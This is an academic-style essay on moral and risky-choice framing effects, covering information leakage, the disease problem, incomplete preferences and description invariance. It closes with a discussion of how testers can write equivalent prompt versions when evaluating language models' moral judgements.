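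People can also convey a recommendation through their choice of default, the option that takes effect if nobody does anything. Countries where everyone is an organ donor unless they opt out have much higher rates of donation than countries where people must sign up. This may be partly because changing the default takes effort, but McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006) found that people also read defaults as advice. Their participants were more likely to think that policymakers wanted people to be donors when donation was the default. People likewise treated automatic enrolment in a retirement plan, or its absence, as implicit financial advice. The option is the same under either default, just as the success rate is the same in either frame, but the person choosing learns what someone else seems to favour.

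It is less clear that leakage explains the disease problem. In an unpublished experiment, Sher and McKenzie gave participants full descriptions of both programmes, such as "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Participants said which programme they preferred and then described both to an imaginary committee, choosing between "be saved" and "die" for each outcome. Of those who preferred the sure option, 81% described the sure option in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. So a committee could learn something about a speaker's preference from how she describes it.

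But most of these speakers described the gamble in both frames, as a chance that 600 people will be saved and a chance that 600 will die. The disease problem uses a single frame for both options. Leakage would explain why people switch only if speakers who talk of lives saved for both options tend to favour the sure one, and McKenzie and colleagues say that nobody had shown this by 2025. The case for leakage is therefore much stronger for descriptions of a single thing, such as a treatment, a team or a piece of beef, than for the disease problem.

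### Grice's account

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known explanation of how people convey more than they literally say. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he proposed that a listener assumes the speaker is cooperating, which involves giving as much information as the conversation needs, saying only what she believes, keeping to the point and being clear. If a remark seems uncooperative, the listener looks for a further thought the speaker could be conveying that would make it cooperative. Grice called what the speaker conveys in this way a *conversational implicature*.

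Grice gives the example of a teacher writing a reference for a student who is applying for a job in philosophy. She writes only that his English is excellent and that he attended tutorials regularly. She must know that the reader wants to hear about his philosophy, and she could have said more because she taught him. The reader concludes that she thinks he is bad at philosophy but doesn't want to write it down. She could have blocked this conclusion without contradicting herself by adding that he is also a fine philosopher. Philosophers call this cancelling an implicature.

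A frame can work in the same way. A doctor who tells a patient that 15% of people die within five years of a treatment could have said, just as briefly and truthfully, that 85% survive. If the patient assumes that the doctor had a reason for mentioning deaths instead, a natural guess is that the death rate is worrying. The doctor can cancel this suggestion by adding that every other treatment is worse.

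Information leakage is a broader idea than implicature, however, because a speaker can leak something that she never meant to convey and might have preferred to keep to herself. Grice's letter writer means her reader to work out what she thinks. The people who reported the dice rolls presumably had no wish to convey anything about the die. A listener could still learn from their reports, because they said what struck them, and what strikes people depends on what they expected. Sher and McKenzie allow that speakers may be more or less aware of why they choose a frame, and Leong and colleagues think that listeners' inferences are largely unconscious.

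### "Is it wrong that I refused?"

Moral questions can also be framed in different ways. Suppose Nina refuses her brother a loan and then asks a friend, "Is it wrong that I refused?" She could have asked, "Is it all right that I refused?" If an act is all right exactly when it isn't wrong, a friend who answers "no" to one question must answer "yes" to the other. But the friend may hear a difference. "Is it wrong?" suggests that someone, possibly her brother, has accused Nina, or that she feels guilty. "Is it all right?" sounds more as if she thinks she behaved acceptably and wants someone to agree.

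A question's wording can also convey a default. The same ruling settles "Do I have to lend him the money?" and "Am I allowed to refuse?", since Nina has to lend the money exactly if she isn't allowed to refuse. But the first wording suggests that she would normally keep the money unless something overrides that, while the second suggests that she would normally lend it unless she is exempt. If siblings in Nina's family routinely lend each other money, one might expect her to ask "Am I allowed to refuse?", and the custom affects what her brother could fairly count on.

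How far the friend's verdict should move depends on how strongly the wording is correlated with the hidden fact. Suppose, using invented figures, that before Nina speaks, the friend thinks there is a 20% chance that she had promised her brother the money. Suppose also that people who have broken a promise ask "Is it wrong?" 60% of the time and "Is it all right?" 40% of the time, and that these percentages are reversed for people who haven't. By Bayes' theorem, the friend should put the chance of a broken promise at 27% after hearing "Is it wrong?" and at 14% after hearing "Is it all right?"

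That is a real difference, and it gives the friend a good reason to ask about promises, but it would seldom justify a different verdict. If she thinks Nina was clearly within her rights unless Nina had made a promise, her verdict should be the same under both wordings, because a promise is unlikely under either. A hint this weak could reasonably change her verdict only if she was already close to undecided. So even when two wordings of a moral question aren't information equivalent, a change of verdict between them is reasonable only if the hint is strong enough to justify it.

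Conscientious people worry about harmless acts, while people who have behaved badly may be sure that they did nothing wrong. If that pattern is strong enough, "Is it wrong that I refused?" is evidence in Nina's favour. Nobody can settle this by studying the sentence. As Sher and McKenzie point out in *Framing Effects*, a researcher can usually tell whether two frames are logically equivalent by inspecting them, but she has to study how people choose between them to find out whether they are information equivalent.

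### Limits of the defence

Leakage justifies a response to a frame only if the listener is responding to what the frame reveals. Someone who recoils from the word "fat", and would recoil just as much if she knew how fatty all the other beef was, can't defend her rating by saying that other shoppers make sensible inferences. Here too, a gap between groups doesn't show how many people are responding to what the frame reveals. In Leong and colleagues' first experiment, 55% of the estimators who read "made" thought the typical player did worse than the one in the file, against 28% of those who read "missed". The other 45% of the "made" group thought the typical player did better. Some may have lowered their estimates from a still higher starting point, and others may not have reacted to the frame at all.

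Listeners also need a reason to trust the speaker. In *Framing Effects, Default Effects, and Trust*, McKenzie, Liersch and Sher found that framing and default effects were weaker when people distrusted the source, and they suggest that default effects might even reverse. We would expect this if people treat a default as advice. An employee who believes that her employer earns a commission on the retirement plan has no reason to take automatic enrolment as advice and may take it as a warning.

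The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier objected to their claim that everyday conversation depends on cooperation. He pointed out that people understand speakers they know to be lying, and that poker players understand one another's claims but ignore them. McKenzie answered that he had meant typical conversation, and that the results show people adjusting when a speaker is unlikely to be cooperative. Mercier's point still matters for frames, because a listener can recognise what a speaker's wording suggests without believing it.

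A speaker who knows how listeners react can take advantage of them. Sher and McKenzie asked participants to persuade someone to choose either the sure option or the gamble in the disease problem, using a single frame for both programmes. Those arguing for the sure option were more likely to pick "saved". Similarly, a butcher can print "75% lean" on beef that is fattier than average. If all butchers print "lean" whatever the fat content, shoppers can learn nothing from the word and should look only at the number. Shoppers who don't realise this will keep inferring that the beef is leaner than average, which used to be a sound conclusion. People who describe their own quarrels and ask for a verdict have a similar incentive to choose favourable words, since most of them would like to hear that they were in the right.

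Framing experiments deliberately break the link between wording and fact. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so a participant is just as likely to read "85% survive" when the treatment is better than the usual one as when it is worse. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, this makes the frame uninformative. But usually only the experimenter knows that the wording was assigned at random. As far as the participant can tell, somebody wrote the sentence to inform her, and in ordinary life it would be sensible to wonder why they put it that way.

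McKenzie and colleagues compare this with a visual illusion in which two table tops drawn in perspective have the same shape on the page, but one looks longer and narrower. Viewers misjudge the drawing because they rely on cues that normally indicate depth. A patient who went blind at three and regained sight through surgery forty years later did not see the illusion, but also had lasting difficulty interpreting images in three dimensions. By analogy, a participant who ignored every frame might do well in laboratory tests but misunderstand her doctor.

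The participant may infer from the wording that the usual treatment saves fewer people, but a coin picked the wording, so it is no evidence of that. Her reasoning is still sound given what she knows, and a benchmark that doesn't disclose that its wording was chosen at random leaves its reader in the same position. Once the experimenter tells her about the coin, she can't appeal to the speaker's choice of words to justify an answer that still depends on the frame.

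## Does "200 will be saved" mean the same as "400 will die"?

It isn't obvious that the two sure options in the disease problem mean the same. If they do, and the choice between "saved" and "die" reveals nothing relevant, people who decide differently depending on the wording have little excuse. Most of the moral framing experiments that McDonald and colleagues pooled used this problem or an adaptation, so a flaw in the pair would weaken much of the evidence that wording distorts moral judgement.

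The argument that the two statements are equivalent rests on subtraction. If 200 of 600 people are saved, 400 die. Mandel (2015), in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, calls this "proof by arithmetic". The subtraction works if the sure option saves exactly 200 people, but neither option includes the word "exactly", which the researchers supply. The reader also has to infer what happens to the people the sure option doesn't mention.

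### The half that nobody mentions

Someone who reads "200 people will be saved" has to infer what happens to the other 400. The gamble specifies the outcome for everyone, since either all 600 live or all 600 die. As Mandel observes, this difference makes the supposedly certain option seem less certain than the risky one.

In 1995 the psychologist Anton Kühberger gave participants the complete description, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved", and the framing effect disappeared. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that researchers can also remove the effect by leaving out part of the gamble, such as the two-thirds chance that nobody will be saved.

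In 2001, the political scientist James Druckman tried a third wording, "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". The framing effect disappeared here too, but Kühberger notes that nobody can tell whether this was because participants read both "saved" and "die" or because they read both numbers.

Completing the description may work both by removing doubt about the other 400 people and by mentioning the deaths alongside the lives saved. A reader who never doubted that the other 400 would die might still find the sure option more appealing when the description leaves out the deaths. That reader is responding to emphasis, which excuses the inconsistency less than a difference in facts would.

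The early experiments were also small, typically with fewer than 100 participants reading complete descriptions, according to *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete* (DeKay, 2026). If 25% of people would choose the gamble in one complete version and 35% in the other, an experiment with 50 people per version would produce a significant difference only about one time in five.

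DeKay ran a much larger experiment with 1,697 American adults recruited online. Each read four scenarios, in which a disease threatened 3,000 people, a drought threatened 24,000 acres of crops, a wildfire threatened 7,200 animals, and \$15,000 was at risk in an investment. In each scenario they chose between a sure option and a gamble with the same average result. DeKay assigned each participant to one of 18 wordings, which varied in whether he described the options as gains or losses and which half of each option's outcome he mentioned. In the 600-person disease problem, for example, the good half of the sure option is that 200 people are saved, or do not die, and the bad half is that 400 are not saved, or die.

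| Sure option mentions | Gamble mentions | Chose gamble, gain wording | Chose gamble, loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good half in gains, bad half in losses (standard problem) | Both halves | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both halves | Both halves | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Good half only | Bad half only | 11.3% | 20.7% |
| Bad half only | Good half only | 62.0% | 82.3% |

The 477 participants who read complete descriptions still showed a framing effect of about 10 points, about two fifths of the 24-point effect among the 118 who read the standard version. The effect appeared whether the sure option or the gamble came first.

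Which halves of the options DeKay mentioned mattered more than whether the wording was about gains or losses. Among people who read about gains, the share choosing the gamble ranged from 11.3% to 62.0%, depending on the halves mentioned. Switching from gains to losses while mentioning the same halves changed the share by 9 to 20 points in the table's last three rows. A tester who compares two half-described options may therefore mostly be measuring the effect of what she left out.

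DeKay explains the results with a scoring rule. A description scores +1 if it mentions only the good half of an option, −1 if it mentions only the bad half and 0 if it mentions both. The higher the gamble's score is relative to the sure option's, the more people choose the gamble. In the standard problem the gamble scores 0, while the sure option scores +1 in the gain version and −1 in the loss version, so the rule predicts the usual switch. But DeKay also found a switch between complete descriptions, which the rule does not predict.

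He repaired the rule by supposing that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and likewise that "200 people will not die" sounds less good than "no people will die". If $V$ is the sure option's original score, its new score is

$$V' = \begin{cases} fV + (1-f) & \text{for gains} \\ fV - (1-f) & \text{for losses} \end{cases}$$

The data gave $f = 0.61$. A complete sure option scores +0.39 in gains and −0.39 in losses, so it sounds slightly good in one version and slightly bad in the other. Under this rule, the remaining difference between gain and loss wordings was no longer significant. DeKay hadn't preregistered the repaired rule, but it also fitted the data from an earlier study better than most of the alternatives. If he is right, the two wordings can sound different even when a tester spells out both halves.

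### "At least 200"

In ordinary speech, people often use a number to mean "at least that many". If a friend asks whether you have ten pounds for the taxi and you have twelve, you can honestly say yes. Jou, Shanteau and Harris (1996) and Mandel (2014) suggested that people may read the disease problem this way, so that "200 people will be saved" means that at least 200 will be.

Under that reading, the two sure options are no longer equivalent. If at least 200 people will be saved, more than 200 may survive, but if at least 400 will die, fewer than 200 may survive. The gamble saves 200 people on average in both versions. Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible should therefore take the sure option in the "saved" version and the gamble in the "die" version, which is what most people do.

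In one of his 2014 experiments, Mandel used a similar problem about 600 people in a war-torn region, then asked participants how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of these, 64% had read it as "at least" that number, 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most". The framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". Mandel also found that 76% of participants had chosen the option that was better given how they had read the two.

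With the standard disease problem, 58% of those who read the "saved" version and 54% of those who read the "die" version said they took the number to mean "at least" that many, even though they had just read an instruction to treat the scientific estimates as exact. A tester can't assume that one general statement at the top of a prompt will settle how readers interpret every number below it.

These answers are weaker evidence about why people chose as they did than they appear. Mandel asked how people had read the number after they had chosen, so some may have picked the reading that made their choice look sensible. He also didn't assign people to a reading. Those who take numbers exactly may be more careful in other ways, which could explain why they showed no framing effect.

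Giving a reason for the number changes how people read it. When Mandel explained that only 200 doses of vaccine would be available, 71% of those in the "saved" version took "200" to mean at most 200, and 64% of those in the "die" version took "400" to mean at least 400. These readings are equivalent, because if at most 200 of the 600 people survive, at least 400 die. Jou and colleagues had earlier given people the same explanation and found no framing effect on their choices. This fits Mandel's account, though the explanation added a fact about the disease as well as clarifying the wording.

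### Adding "exactly"

If the "at least" reading causes the framing effect, putting "exactly" in front of the numbers should remove it. Mandel tried this with about 38 people per version. With the original wording, 58% chose the sure option in the "saved" version and 26% in the "die" version. With "exactly", 59% and 43% did. The gap fell from 32 points to 16, but the reduction was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.293). With so few people, the 16-point gap is compatible with anything from a small effect in the opposite direction to a gap of nearly 40 points.

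Two behavioural scientists, Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson, reran the experiment with about 98 people per version and reported the result in *Exactly*, a post on their blog, Data Colada (Joe and Leif, 2013). The framing effect was strong even with the word "exactly" added (*p* < 0.001). Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been running a version with "exactly" in his classes for years. Among 250 students over two years, 63% chose the certain option when it was described as saving 200 people, and 25% chose it when it was described as letting 400 die.

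Later work supports the same conclusion. Claus and Walch (2024) found a significant framing effect with the German equivalent of "exactly", but the effect reversed with the equivalent of "at most". We would expect this reversal if people respond sensibly to the number, because "at most 200 saved" makes the sure option worse and "at most 400 deaths" makes it better. Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) trained participants to fill in the missing half of an option themselves, and still found framing effects.

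In these experiments, readers respond to a minimum or maximum when they see one, but the framing effect doesn't depend on their seeing one. A reader who knows that exactly 200 of 600 people will be saved can work out that the other 400 won't be. If she still switches her choice between the two wordings, a vague number can't be the reason.

She may not do the subtraction. That would explain why adding "exactly" did so little in Simmons and Nelson's experiment, while stating both how many are saved and how many die removed more than half of the effect in DeKay's. The comparison is rough because the experiments used different scenarios and people.

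DeKay's figures alone can't show which account is right, because the simplest form of the "at least" account gives each of his 18 wordings the same score as his original rule about good and bad halves does. People's choices would look the same whether they had misread the number or reacted to the tone.

Two of his findings count against the "at least" account. People still switched when they were given both the number saved and the number not saved, although these add up to the whole group and so can't be read as minimums. The wording of the gamble also affected choices nearly twice as much as the wording of the sure option, whereas Mandel had found that people were less likely to read a minimum into the gamble.

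However, some people still don't read the number as exact when both halves are spelled out. When Mandel spelled them out, 24% of participants said that the number meant "at least", 17% said "at most" and 59% said "exactly". He found no framing effect on choices in that condition. But DeKay's complete descriptions did not add "exactly", so some of the 10-point gap may come from people who still read the number as a minimum.

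### Money

McKenzie and colleagues raise a different objection to the "at least" reading. People also switch when they choose between gambles for money. There, a sure payment of \$500 can hardly mean at least \$500, because the rules of the gamble fix the amount, whereas a forecast of deaths can turn out to be too low.

This works better for gambles than for money in general. DeKay found framing effects in his investment scenario too, but readers could easily take a forecast that \$5,000 of an investment will be saved to mean at least \$5,000.

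The two versions of a money gamble may not be equivalent either. Kühberger explains that researchers usually give participants some money first, because it is hard to recruit people to lose their own savings. One group might choose between winning \$2 for certain and a one-third chance of winning \$6. The other group receives \$6 and chooses between losing \$4 for certain and a two-thirds chance of losing it all. Both groups face the same final sums, but the second is asked to give money back. Anyone who thinks that taking money from people differs from not giving it to them will say that the versions differ in more than wording. In money gambles, then, the switch can occur without an "at least" reading, but whether it is a mistake remains open.

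Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner (2002) compared real and hypothetical payments and found the usual framing effect only when the sums were larger. With small sums people took the gamble under either wording.

### "It's good that 400 people will die"

The linguist Bart Geurts argued in 2011 that the two descriptions differ in meaning even if the arithmetic is right. If two phrases mean the same thing, swapping one for the other in a longer sentence should not change what the sentence means. But putting "It's good that" in front of each description makes the first sound kind and the second monstrous. McKenzie and colleagues reply that it is unclear why a difference in meaning should affect choice unless the two descriptions also give the listener different information.

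The reply seems right for choices, though not for every question a tester might ask. We call an outcome good by comparing it with something else. "It's good that 200 people will be saved" suggests a comparison with nobody being saved, while "It's good that 400 people will die" suggests one with nobody dying. In the disease problem, the comparison is already set, because people have to choose between the sure option and the gamble. "It's better that 200 people are saved than that we take the gamble" and "It's better that 400 people die than that we take the gamble" are either both true or both false, however callous the second sounds. Geurts's point therefore gives people no reason to switch programmes, but it does give them a reason to answer differently if a tester describes one outcome and asks how good it is.

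Information leakage might still justify the switch, though McKenzie and colleagues concede that nobody has established this. The speaker's omissions might reveal which option she favours. In the "saved" version, she mentions both halves of the gamble but only the good half of the sure option, as she might if she favoured the sure option. In the "die" version, she mentions only the bad half of the sure option. To test this idea, researchers would need to find out whether speakers who favour one programme describe it more selectively than the other, and whether listeners notice.

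### Writing a pair that means the same

A tester can prevent much of this dispute by stating both halves of every option and fixing every number. "Exactly 200 of the 600 people will be saved and the other 400 will not be saved" can then be paired with "Exactly 400 of the 600 people will die and the other 200 will not die." The gamble should be described in the same way. Both precautions are needed because some people still read the numbers as minimums when both halves are stated, and "exactly" alone leaves half of the outcome unmentioned. The tester should expect a smaller framing effect with these descriptions.

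Everyday moral cases need the same care. Suppose one version of a story reads "Tom has paid back £200 of the £600 that his sister lent him" and the other reads "Tom still owes his sister £400." In the first version, his sister may have told him to forget the rest, which the second rules out, so a reader who blames Tom only after the second has not contradicted herself. To make the two comparable, the tester could write in both that Tom borrowed exactly £600, has repaid exactly £200 and still owes £400, and change only the order of these facts.

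## Can a good reasoner answer differently when the wording adds no information?

Suppose both versions of a question give exact numbers and spell out both halves of each option, and the reader knows that a coin toss picked the wording. If she still answers the two versions differently, she can't say that she learned something from the wording. Several philosophers and psychologists think this may be reasonable, mainly because her values may not settle which option is better.

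### Options that nobody has ranked

Description invariance depends on completeness, an assumption that is not among the four Tversky and Kahneman ranked. Completeness is the assumption that a rational person faced with any two options prefers one of them or values them exactly equally. McKenzie and colleagues see no good argument for it. For example, a shopper may value a hat at somewhere between \$10 and \$20 without having an exact price above which she would refuse to buy it. She has *incomplete preferences* if, for some pairs of options, she neither prefers one nor values them exactly equally.

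Their worked example involves options that score points on two attributes. To make it concrete, imagine that Priya is choosing a flat and scores each one for quiet and for light, so that (5, 5) means five points for each. She thinks that a point of quiet is worth between two and three points of light, but her values are no more precise than that. If $w$ is the weight she gives to quiet, a flat's total is $w$ times its quiet score plus its light score. The flat at (5, 5) compares with two others as follows:

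$$(5w+5)-(4w+6)=w-1 \qquad\qquad (5w+5)-(4w+7.5)=w-2.5$$

The first difference is always positive because $w$ is between 2 and 3, so Priya's values rank (5, 5) above (4, 6). The second difference ranges from −0.5 to +0.5, so her values do not rank (5, 5) above or below (4, 7.5).

Her neighbour Sam is sure that quiet counts exactly 2.5 times as much as light, so both flats total 17.5 for him and he is indifferent between them. If the landlord of the second flat cleans the windows and raises its score to (4, 7.6), Sam must now prefer it, because any improvement breaks an exact tie. Priya still has no ranking, since the difference in totals now runs from −0.6 to +0.4. She cannot rank (5, 5) against any flat that scores 4 for quiet and between 7 and 8 for light.

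If people ranked every pair of options as Sam does, exact ties would be rare, and someone who chose differently under two equivalent descriptions would almost certainly have picked the worse option once. This doesn't follow for Priya, who might take the (5, 5) flat when the advertisement starts with the quiet and the (4, 7.5) flat when it starts with the light. Neither choice conflicts with her values, so neither is an error. But if an advertisement leads her to take (4, 6) over (5, 5), she has made a mistake by her own standards, however vague they are.

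The disease problem is unusual because Tversky and Kahneman designed both programmes to save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors is therefore indifferent between them and, as McKenzie and colleagues point out, may choose either one under either wording. A tester could check for this indifference by raising the sure option from 200 people to 210. Someone who had been indifferent would then have to choose the sure option every time, while someone with incomplete preferences might still choose either.

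The defence permits people to switch, but it doesn't explain why, in real framing effects, most of those who switch do so in the same direction. It also leaves a practical worry, since an estate agent who knows how Priya reacts can decide which flat she rents. She has made no mistake, but the agent's interests have settled the choice instead of her own.

Incomplete preferences can also leave a person worse off when she chooses repeatedly. Suppose Priya already rents the (5, 5) flat, swaps it for the (4, 7.5) flat, and then swaps that for one that scores (5, 4.8). Her values permit each swap, but she ends up in a flat that is certainly worse than her first. To avoid this, she has to take account of what she has given up. McKenzie and colleagues accept this and say that a rational person who chooses arbitrarily must let some earlier choices guide later ones.

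People seem to do something similar already. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) asked students whether they would buy various goods at a price matching the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked the most they would pay. Students with high numbers offered more, even though the numbers were arbitrary, but nearly all students still offered more for the better of two wines. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that this habit of choosing consistently from an arbitrary starting point protects people from the harmful kind of inconsistency.

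Philosophers still disagree about whether rational people can have incomplete preferences. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, sets out a puzzle about how people with such preferences should choose when outcomes are uncertain. He proposes a new theory of choice for them, but also asks whether the puzzle shows that preferences must be complete. Ordinary people's values are imprecise either way, but the dispute matters to whether that imprecision is a defence for answering differently or merely a common failing.

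### Agamemnon's two descriptions

Priya's values are vague, but people can also have clear values that conflict. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student who felt a duty to leave France and fight the Nazis, and a duty to stay with his mother, who depended on him. The two duties clearly ranked his options in opposite orders, and he had no further principle for deciding between them. McKenzie and colleagues treat value conflict as another source of incomplete preferences.

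The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez thinks that in such cases it can be rational to value the same thing differently under different descriptions. His main example in *Against extensionality* (2022) comes from a play by Aeschylus. Agamemnon is leading the Greek fleet to Troy when the wind drops, and he learns that the goddess Artemis will let him sail only if he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He prefers Following Artemis's Will to Failing his Ships and People, and Failing his Ships and People to Murdering his Daughter. Yet he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

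If $o$ is Iphigenia's death, $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the two ways of framing it, and $A$ is the alternative of refusing, his preferences are

$$F_1(o) \succ A \succ F_2(o)$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to". Bermúdez calls this pattern quasi-cyclical. Someone with truly cyclical preferences prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so whatever she picks, there is something she prefers to it. Agamemnon doesn't prefer $F_2(o)$ to $F_1(o)$, so the circle never closes.

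Macbeth is his other example. Macbeth would rather fulfil his duty to King Duncan, as kinsman and host, than murder him. He would also rather bravely take the throne than back away from his resolution. He knows that taking the throne means murdering the king, and that doing his duty means backing away. The second comparison describes both options differently, as in the disease problem, and his preference reverses completely.

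Bermúdez claims that only some framing effects are rational. In the standard experiments, he says, people fail to notice that the descriptions match and retract their answers when somebody points it out, whereas Agamemnon knows that his descriptions match. This contrast is too sharp, since in Frisch's experiments a third to a half of the people who had switched stood by it afterwards. Bermúdez expects rational framing effects only where a problem has several conflicting dimensions and the person can't resolve the conflict by ignoring all the frames but one or by fitting them into a larger frame. There, he argues, a frame draws attention to one set of reasons and the emotions that go with them, and a many-sided response may be the right one.

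He thinks this ability has practical uses. A person tempted by a drink can strengthen her resolve by deliberately seeing it as the end of three months' sobriety. People in a dispute may have to adopt each other's description of it before they can make progress. Two people may each do better by cheating whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. In that situation, someone who asks "what should we do?" may cooperate where someone who asks "what should I do?" would not.

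One objection is that Agamemnon's preferences are circular. If he knows that the two descriptions refer to the same death, he both prefers that death to refusing and prefers refusing to that death. Bermúdez answers that people choose between outcomes seen in a certain way, never between bare outcomes, so "the death as obedience" and "the death as murder" can rank differently.

The philosopher Sarah Fisher disputed this answer in a commentary published with his article. She argued that because Agamemnon knows both frames describe one outcome, Bermúdez has no good reason to confine Agamemnon's preferences to framed outcomes. Fisher (2023) makes the same point about names in *Description invariance*. Someone who knows that Cicero and Tully were the same Roman has no reason to judge Cicero's oratory and Tully's oratory separately. Agamemnon can't bring about the obedience without the murder,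 so when he acts, he has to decide about the death itself.

Agamemnon may also not have the two preferences that Bermúdez attributes to him. "Considering only the goddess and the fleet, I should do it" and "considering only my daughter, I should not" are consistent, because each sets some considerations aside. He contradicts himself only if he holds both views with everything considered. Before he decides, he seems to have no overall preference. Bermúdez could reply that sometimes no larger frame is available in which to consider everything. But then Agamemnon's ranking is incomplete, which explains his trouble and still allows that he is ranking outcomes rather than descriptions. Sher and McKenzie's *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, another commentary on the article, also connects Bermúdez's cases to incomplete preferences.

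I find this the best way to understand the examples, but I have one reservation about their use in ethics. Judging a case fairly may well require looking at it from several sides. A reader who has thought of Iphigenia's death only as obedience has missed something important. That is a reason to consider all the frames before answering, but it doesn't justify an answer that depends on which frame came last. Macbeth shows the danger, because "bravely taking the throne" leaves out the killing of the king. Anyone who approves of the deed under that description is overlooking a fact she knows.

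### Knowing that two descriptions match

Fisher accepts that equivalent descriptions should get equal evaluations, but she thinks theorists have stated the rule too crudely for people who don't know everything. She imagines a history student who admires Cicero's speeches against Catiline and is unimpressed by Tully's legal defences. He rates Cicero above Tully, which is coherent because he doesn't know that they were the same man.

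But not knowing that two descriptions fit the same thing doesn't always excuse evaluating it differently. In another of Fisher's examples, a customer tries on a yellow dress without knowing that Givenchy made it. She would rate its fit higher if the shop assistant called it "the Givenchy one" than if he called it "the yellow one". She doesn't know that both labels describe the same dress, but she has just worn it, and the brand tells her nothing more about how it fits. Fisher concludes that this ignorance excuses different evaluations only if the person also thinks that the descriptions might apply to different things, and that those things might differ in a way that would justify the different evaluations.

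The rule also has to allow for how people understood a description when they answered. Under Kahneman's lenient rule, a person judges the two wordings side by side. Fisher objects that the comparison may change how the person interprets them. Someone who reads only that a basketball player "made 40% of his shots" may take this to mean at least 40%. Beside "missed 60%", she may take both figures as exact and agree that they match. That agreement doesn't show that her earlier answer was unreasonable.

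Fisher admits that this is speculative. She also suggests that people may be unable to notice or report a change in their own reading. That would make her defence hard to refute, since people's denials that they read the words differently would be weak evidence against it. The best check is to rule out the alternative readings before calling a response irrational, as Fisher recommends to experimenters.

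Finally, the rule depends on what counts as the same object. A player's performance might be just the 40% of shots he made, or it might include how that figure compares with other players'. If it includes the comparison, a listener who infers from "made" that 40% is unusually good is judging a different performance, so the rule doesn't apply to her. If it doesn't, she is judging the same performance in what may be a different context, and she would break a simple version of the rule. Fisher adds an exception for relevant differences in context, so that she doesn't break the rule in either case.

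Moral cases raise the same question. When Nina refuses her brother a loan, the act might be just the refusal, or it might include her family's custom of lending. Either way, a friend who reasonably infers the custom from Nina's wording can judge her more harshly. But if the wording itself counts as part of the act, no two descriptions describe the same act, and nobody can break the rule. Fisher avoids this by excusing a difference in evaluation only when the suspected difference in the facts would justify it.

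None of these exceptions applies to a reader who has exact, complete descriptions, knows that they match and knows that a coin toss chose the wording. Fisher's rule requires her to evaluate the options the same way each time. Fisher sees less need than Bermúdez to restrict the rule, because much of the behaviour that seems to break it may not do so. The rule is compatible with incomplete preferences because it governs evaluations rather than choices. If Priya regards the two flats as unranked under both advertisements, she evaluates them the same way even if she picks a different one each time.

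### Deciding in a different order

In *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004), the philosophers Natalie Gold and Christian List argue that the fault lies in what a person already believes before she reads the question. They suppose that she considers a series of claims one at a time, going with her initial inclination on each unless the claims she has already accepted settle it. On their account, a framing effect occurs when two presentations lead her to consider the claims in different orders, and those orders lead her to different verdicts on the claim in question.

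Suppose Nina promised her brother £500 and then refused to hand it over because he had begun gambling. Her friend is inclined to accept that people must always keep their promises, and also that nobody ever has to pay for another person's gambling. Asked whether Nina was wrong to break her word, the friend thinks of promises first and concludes that she was. She then has to make an exception to the gambling rule for promised money. Asked whether Nina was wrong to withhold gambling money, the friend thinks of gambling first, concludes that Nina did nothing wrong, and has to make an exception to the rule about promises instead. She has the same facts both times, and each line of reasoning is valid.

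The friend's two principles can't both be true without exceptions, but she may not notice this until a case involves both. Gold and List call such inclinations implicitly inconsistent. They treat the effects of wording and question order as the same thing, which is useful because most of Demaree-Cotton's evidence concerned order.

The account explains framing effects without excusing them. Priya never accepts that one flat is better than the other, so her two choices don't contradict each other. Nina's friend does contradict herself, because she first accepts that Nina was wrong and then that Nina wasn't. To resolve the contradiction, the friend has to decide how far promises bind when the money will be spent on gambling, or admit that she doesn't know.

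### What consistency still requires

Someone whose values don't rank two options can defend choosing differently on different occasions, but she can't defend saying that one option is better. If Priya says the quiet flat is better after reading one advertisement, and the light flat is better after reading the other, her values support neither claim. She can consistently say both times that either flat would do, and still choose a different one each time. Sartre gave his student this kind of answer when he told him that he was free and had to choose for himself.

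A good reasoner has less room to answer differently when judging a single act than when choosing between options, because two readers who give opposite verdicts on Nina's refusal can't both be right. The case may be borderline, with no fact about whether Nina was wrong, but then both readers have claimed too much and should have said that it could go either way. So a changed verdict between morally equivalent versions still shows a mistake, though the mistake may be overconfidence.

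The duty to treat like cases alike also limits arbitrary choice. A magistrate may find that the reasons favour neither a £100 fine nor a £150 fine over the other. He can pick either for the first driver, but the next driver who does exactly the same thing can fairly ask for the same amount.

Suppose that a language model receives the student's dilemma in two wordings. It answers the first by saying that he has a duty to stay with his mother and that leaving would be wrong, and the second by saying that he has a duty to fight and that staying would be wrong. Each reply asserts a different single right answer, so at least one of them is wrong. A defender might borrow the argument that McKenzie and colleagues gave to participants in their third experiment, that a hard problem has no single right answer, but if that argument is sound, both replies are wrong.

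The defence does cover a model that leans towards staying in one reply and towards leaving in the other, provided it says each time that both courses are defensible. The model may also dwell on different considerations in each reply, as long as it doesn't present them as decisive. But the student may be able to rank the options by his own values even if the model can't. He has to live with the decision, and he may know that his mother's needs matter more to him than the model assumes. A good adviser would tell him which considerations could settle the choice and let him weigh them.

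A tester who records only a label can't tell these two models apart. None of Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's five labels covers cases where two verdicts are equally defensible, so a model that regards a case as finely balanced still has to choose one, and the wording may determine which. Their prompt also requests a paragraph of explanation, which is more informative here because the model can say in it that the other verdict would have been reasonable too.

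## Which changes to a case matter morally?

To decide whether two versions of a case are morally equivalent, a tester needs some account of what makes a feature of the case morally relevant.

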